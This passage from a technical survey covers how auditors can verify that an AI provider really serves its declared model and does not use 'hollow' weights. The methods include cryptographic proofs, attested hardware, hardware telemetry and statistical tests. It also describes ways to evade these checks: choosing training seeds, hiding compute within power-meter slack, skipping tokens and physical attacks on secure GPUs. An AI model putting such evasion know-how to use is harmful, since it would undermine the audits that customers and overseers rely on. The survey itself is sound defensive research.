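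### Proving facts about the weights

A provider that won't show anyone its weights could instead prove facts about them. Gong and colleagues suggest, for example, proving that certain matrices are not entirely zero. The proof systems described earlier already contain most of what this requires. The extension of an all-zero matrix is 0 everywhere, while that of any other matrix is almost certainly not 0 at a random point. The provider can therefore keep the extension's value at a random point hidden and show that it isn't 0 by proving that it has an inverse.

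In the sumcheck example, the matrix A had the value 9 at the point (2, 4). The inverse of 9 modulo 101 is 45, because 9 · 45 = 405 = 4 · 101 + 1. Zero has no inverse, so a provider with an all-zero matrix couldn't complete the proof. To show that two blocks of a matrix differ, the provider would do the same with their difference.

The overhead of separate proofs for every matrix seems a minor problem, though Gong and colleagues object that it would be substantial. The commitment fixes the weights, so the provider has to prove such facts once per commitment, not once per reply. A model with 32 layers and six matrices in each would need 192 proofs that a matrix isn't zero. Counting the zeros in each matrix would take more work, since the proof has to cover every weight, but the provider could spread that work over millions of replies.

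Their other objection is much harder to answer, because weights can be non-zero and still add nothing. Some of the widened models described earlier have no zeros and no visible repetition. A verifier would need a proof that no other ghost weights fit the declared architecture, which Gong and colleagues expect to be difficult in general. Computer scientists know no efficient way to find the smallest circuit that computes the same function as a given one.

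A very strict rule might also reject honest models. Trained models often contain units that hardly affect the output, which is why developers can compress these models. Structural proofs are therefore most useful against a provider that uses the published attack unchanged.

### Proving how the model was trained

A proof of training shows that the committed weights came from running a stated training procedure on committed data. Layers that went through a long training run are unlikely to be empty, so such a proof could rule out hollow models. It would also remove the provider's saving on training.

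Whether a hollow model would pass depends on the starting weights. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's errors. In an all-zero layer without biases, changing one weight has no effect, because the signal still passes through another matrix of zeros. Ordinary training therefore leaves the layer at zero, however long it runs. A provider that could choose its starting weights could follow the declared procedure exactly and still produce a hollow model. The procedure therefore has to require random starting weights, and the provider must not control the random numbers.

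In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained a classifier with one random seed and then trained 1,000 more with other seeds. By choosing among these, a dishonest trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the models' confident predictions and still truthfully prove that it had followed the training procedure.

The alternative ways to choose the training seed all have drawbacks. A verifier can choose it, but the provider can't train a new model for every verifier. Using a hash of the commitment to the training data as the seed doesn't help much, because the provider can change the random number in the commitment until it gets a seed it likes. If the seed is a hash of the data itself, the provider has to prove that it hashed the right data, which adds a lot of work.

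Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring how the training went and proving that the result is close to the best possible model. This works for *convex* problems, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. With a suitable penalty on large weights, of strength λ, the distance between the trained weights w and the best weights w* has a simple limit:

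```
‖w − w*‖  ≤  ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ
```

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient, which measures how steeply the error changes at w. If the gradient has length 0.001 and λ is 0.5, the weights are at most 0.002 from the best ones. The provider doesn't have to find the best weights, and the circuit can be up to 246 times smaller than one that covers the whole training run. Ghost weights would fail unless they happened to be near the best ones. But Tan and colleagues tested the method on two simple kinds of classifier. Researchers have recast some neural networks as convex problems, but developers don't train large language models that way.

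Proving each step of a training run takes far longer. *zkLLMPoT* cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each step of training VGG-11, an image classifier. For the largest language models, one published estimate puts the overhead at about 500,000 times the training itself.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that sampling could reduce the developer's overhead during training to 2–10%. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the architecture. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, while devices on the network record hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer reruns them and proves that the results match both sets of hashes. The network records prevent the developer from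 inventing a whole training run afterwards.

The extra cost would be $2–10 million on a $100 million run of a model the size of Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights), not counting the proofs. Most of that comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time, which they normally don't. Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

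### Proving how good the model is

A customer who cares about quality doesn't need a proof of training if the provider proves a benchmark score for the committed weights, as South, Camuto and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The provider can publish a separate proof for each answer, which lets outsiders calculate other results, such as accuracy for different groups of people. It can also combine the proofs into one that reveals only the score.

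In 2024, the main obstacle was the time and storage that proofs required. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a language model with only 250,000 weights, and the proving key took up 219 gigabytes. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days, while FlashProve would take a few hours with a far larger model.

The score means little if the provider knew the test data when it chose the weights, as Luck and colleagues showed. To address this, *zkLLMPoT* has the auditor first choose how to score the model and which scores are acceptable. The provider then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test data. Finally, the provider runs the model on the data and proves the score. The system proves nothing about the training run, although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training".

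The score can be the model's average error in predicting the next token, or the difference in error between texts about two groups of people. An unusually low error on one text suggests that the model memorised it. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

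A hollow model can pass this kind of test only with the small model's score, so it fails if the auditor demands a score that only good large models reach. If it reaches that score anyway, customers get the quality they paid for, at least on the kinds of task in the test. The test can include subjects that buyers can't easily check, such as rare diseases. The auditor needs new questions for each new commitment, because the provider sees the old ones during the test and can train its next model on them.

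### Proving that the work was done

None of these proofs shows how much computation the provider did for a reply. Cryptocurrency designers need evidence of computation, and some researchers have tried to make that computation useful as well. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes a scheme in which participants multiply any two matrices that someone wants multiplied.

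The participant first adds random matrices E and F, so that nobody can choose easy inputs. It multiplies the sums and then removes the noise:

```
AB  =  (A + E)(B + F)  −  AF  −  E(B + F)
```

If E and F were completely random, removing the noise would take as much work as the multiplication. The scheme therefore uses low-rank matrices, each the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and noise of rank 64, the two corrections take about 6% as many multiplications as the main product.

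However, the noise's low rank creates a new shortcut. In an empty layer, B is all zeros, so the noisy product is (A + E)F, which is easy to calculate because F has low rank. A proof based on the result alone would therefore be weak evidence that the participant did the work. The scheme instead bases the proof on the transcript, the intermediate results of a prescribed multiplication algorithm, so the participant has to carry out the steps.

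Under such a scheme, a provider could still pass with a hollow model, but it would have to do the multiplications for the empty layers and would save no computation. The provider would have to commit to the transcript when it sends the reply. Otherwise, it could wait for the audit and do the full work only for the replies that auditors picked. The scheme doesn't measure quality, since multiplying by a useless matrix also counts as work.

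*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a cryptocurrency whose participants earn rewards by answering users' prompts with a public model. The paper defines a model as having *computational independence* if nobody can get the right output with a calculation much shallower than the honest one, even after preparing in advance. A calculation's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations that must follow one another. A twelve-layer model with six empty layers lacks this property if the definition forbids halving the depth, because skipping the empty layers roughly halves the chain.

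Measuring the longest chain of sequential operations makes it harder to exclude a copied hidden state. Widening a layer mostly adds operations that run in parallel, so the small model's chain is almost as long as the declared model's. A definition that protects services with secret weights would have to count all the operations.

Wong and colleagues also have only experimental evidence that language models have the property. They added slight random noise to GPT-2's embeddings and ran the same prompt repeatedly. After five tokens, the outputs differed more than 99% of the time, which suggests that a participant can't reuse earlier results. The experiment doesn't rule out a shorter way to calculate each output. People outside the company can look for one only if the model's weights are public.

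### Running the model in attested hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, which even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. The hardware also signs a record, called an *attestation*, of the software it loaded, and a customer can check this record remotely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for language models. The processor and the GPU each supply an attestation and encrypt the data that passes between them, and the GPU releases its keys only after the attestations pass.

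If the attested program loads the committed weights and runs every layer of the declared architecture, a provider could still give it a hollow model, but the program would do the multiplications for the empty layers too. The provider would save nothing on serving. It would still avoid training a large model, though, and its replies would be no better.

The attested program can also examine the weights. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes using such hardware to attest to a generative model's properties. A provider could let an inspector's program look for empty layers or measure a benchmark score inside the protected memory, without any human inspector seeing the weights.

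Gong and colleagues describe the slowdown from attested hardware as modest, so a provider could cover every reply instead of a small sample. But unlike a zero-knowledge proof, attestation requires customers to trust the manufacturers' hardware, firmware and signing keys.

Physical attacks are a weakness here. *PAL*M* doesn't cover them, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's protected GPUs, notes that sophisticated physical attacks are outside the system's threat model. This matters when the provider is dishonest, because it may own the machines and can take as long as it needs to open them. The exclusion may be reasonable for a customer whose concern is hackers.

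Researchers have found several ways around the protection. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites an attack on Intel server processors that uses a device placed between the processor and memory. Another attack from 2025 follows a protected program step by step and monitors its use of the processor's cache. A provider that rents its machines from an independent cloud company has fewer chances to tamper with them, but customers then have to trust that company and check that the machines are in its data centre.

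### Measuring the hardware

An auditor can also try to measure the GPU's work directly. WAVE, which shares three authors with the Hollow-LLM paper, reads the GPU's performance counters, which record how many arithmetic operations a program carries out and how many bytes it loads. The project's code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes a test of whether a model is at least as large as the provider claims. The test searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same counts, and rejects the claim if it finds one.

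One test case uses a claimed minimum size 1.25 times the actual size, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a provider that sells a 32-layer model as a 40-layer one. If the counters are correct, WAVE could therefore detect even a modest overstatement, because the empty layers add nothing to the counts while the provider is serving customers.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A reply that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds. The auditor would therefore have to measure only a sample of replies, without the provider knowing in advance which ones. Measuring afterward would be useless, because the provider could run all the declared layers just for the measurement.

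Rahman and Tajdari use simpler readings that add no measurable delay, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their program detects whether a GPU is training a model, which matters if a data centre uses a hollow model to free chips for secret training. It was right 98.2% of the time on nine types of GPU, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. On the hardest disguised training runs, which were of a kind new to the program, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

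Both methods depend on readings from chips that the provider controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the tamper-resistant hardware needed to protect such readings doesn't exist yet. It studies an alternative, a power meter placed outside the machine and out of the provider's reach.

Hidden work is hard to detect from energy use because the same calculation can use different amounts of energy, depending on the numbers, their format and the chip's voltage. Suppose the declared work could use anything from 70 to 100 units of energy. A provider can run it for 70 and use the other 30 for hidden work without arousing suspicion. On Nvidia A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, meter readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116%.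 The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster.

If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit falls to 5.9%. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, that is still the work of 59 chips. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. Kimpson and colleagues mention hollow models as one reason inference proofs alone can't establish this.

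### Testing the replies

Gong and colleagues cite a statistical test by Zhu and colleagues that uses ranks to compare a service with the genuine model. The auditor runs the genuine model several times on a prompt, scores every reply, and notes where the service's reply ranks. If the service uses the genuine model, every rank is equally likely. A different model tends to produce too many high or low ranks over many prompts. Tests on text alone can still miss small changes such as quantisation.

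An auditor who has the weights can do better by fixing the random seed. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a separate server repeats the calculation and estimates how likely the genuine model was to choose each token. The method is meant to catch thieves who steal a model's weights by hiding them in its replies, but it flags any unexpected output. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

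None of these tests detects a hollow model if the reference is the committed model itself, because the small model gives exactly the same replies. An auditor who has only the commitment can at most find signs in the model's behaviour that it is weaker than its size implies. Gong and colleagues recommend sending difficult prompts during audits and checking how the replies vary with the random seed or the wording of the prompt, but note that benchmark results are a poor way to estimate the number of weights. Response time isn't conclusive either, since a provider can add an artificial delay.

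They also suggest disabling attention heads or feed-forward units to see how much worse the replies get. The provider would have to run this test, so the result is only another claim unless the provider proves it. An inference proof could cover the test if the auditor specified the declared architecture with one layer left out and the provider used the same commitment. The token scores would stay the same if that layer was empty and would almost always change if it was trained. Like structural proofs, this test catches the known empty layers but not every ghost weight.

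Fingerprint tests share a further weakness, which is that a provider may be able to imitate the answers they look for.

### Hiding test tokens in encrypted prompts

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that let a provider run a model without reading the prompt, so the provider can't prepare for a test hidden in it. The customer adds three test tokens at random positions and sets the attention mask so that they don't affect the rest of the text. The provider returns token scores for every position, and the customer compares those for the test tokens with scores that a trusted party calculated in advance.

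In experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, genuine models passed easily. When the same model ran twice, rounding changed the test scores by a total of at most 10.9. One more training step changed them by at least 471, and 8-bit quantisation by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues suggest a threshold of 15 to 20.

A provider can still save work by processing only some of the tokens. If it skips one random token in a 100-token prompt that includes three test tokens, it has a 97% chance of skipping an ordinary token and passing. To prevent this, a second version adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt. A small program then identifies the pattern from the model's final hidden state at each position. A provider that skips a position has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern there.

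The program is right about 99% of the time at each position. If its mistakes were independent, an honest provider would fail at at least one position in 63% of 100-token prompts. Customers would have to tolerate a few mismatches, which would again let a provider skip a few tokens.

Pal and colleagues ran this version with SIGMA, a method that splits the calculation between two parties. Generating one token with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM on the same kind of GPU. For 100 tokens, the times were 38 minutes and about 10 hours. The newest proof systems are also much faster than zkLLM, and the private method of Gupta and colleagues is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA.

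The test tokens show which model processed the prompt if the two parties don't collude and whoever prepared the reference scores was honest. The method also assumes public weights, which anyone could already inspect for empty layers. If the weights were secret, someone would have to calculate the reference scores from the committed model, and a model with empty layers would match its own scores.

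### Comparing the defences

The table compares the defences on four failures: a provider changes the model after committing, commits to hollow weights, serves a poor-quality model, or misreports how much computation it does. It assumes the trust each defence requires is justified.

| Defence | Swap after commitment | Hollow weights | Low quality | Misreported compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference proof with a secret commitment | Caught in audited replies | Missed | Missed | Missed |
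| Inference proof with published or inspected weights | Caught in audited replies | Visible to anyone with the weights | Testable with the known weights | Undeclared work missed |
| Structural proofs | Needs inference proofs | Known forms caught, others possibly missed | Missed | Missed |
| Proof of training from random starting weights | Needs inference proofs | Unlikely to pass | Missed | Covers training, not serving |
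| Proven score on questions chosen after the commitment | Needs inference proofs | Pass with the small model's score | Caught on the tested tasks | Missed |
| Proof of useful work during serving | Missed | Pass, but save no serving work | Missed | Shows a minimum, not hidden work |
| Attested hardware | Caught in every reply | Save no serving work; visible if the program inspects the weights | Caught if the program runs a benchmark | Covers only the attested chips |
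| Performance counters | Caught if the size changes enough | Caught while serving | Missed | Covers only the measured chips |
| Outside power meter | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sets a loose upper limit |
| Statistical test against a reference | Often caught, but small changes can pass | Missed if the committed model is the reference | Gives some evidence | Missed |
| Test tokens in encrypted prompts | Caught if the weights are public | Visible in public weights without the test | Testable with the public weights | Missed |
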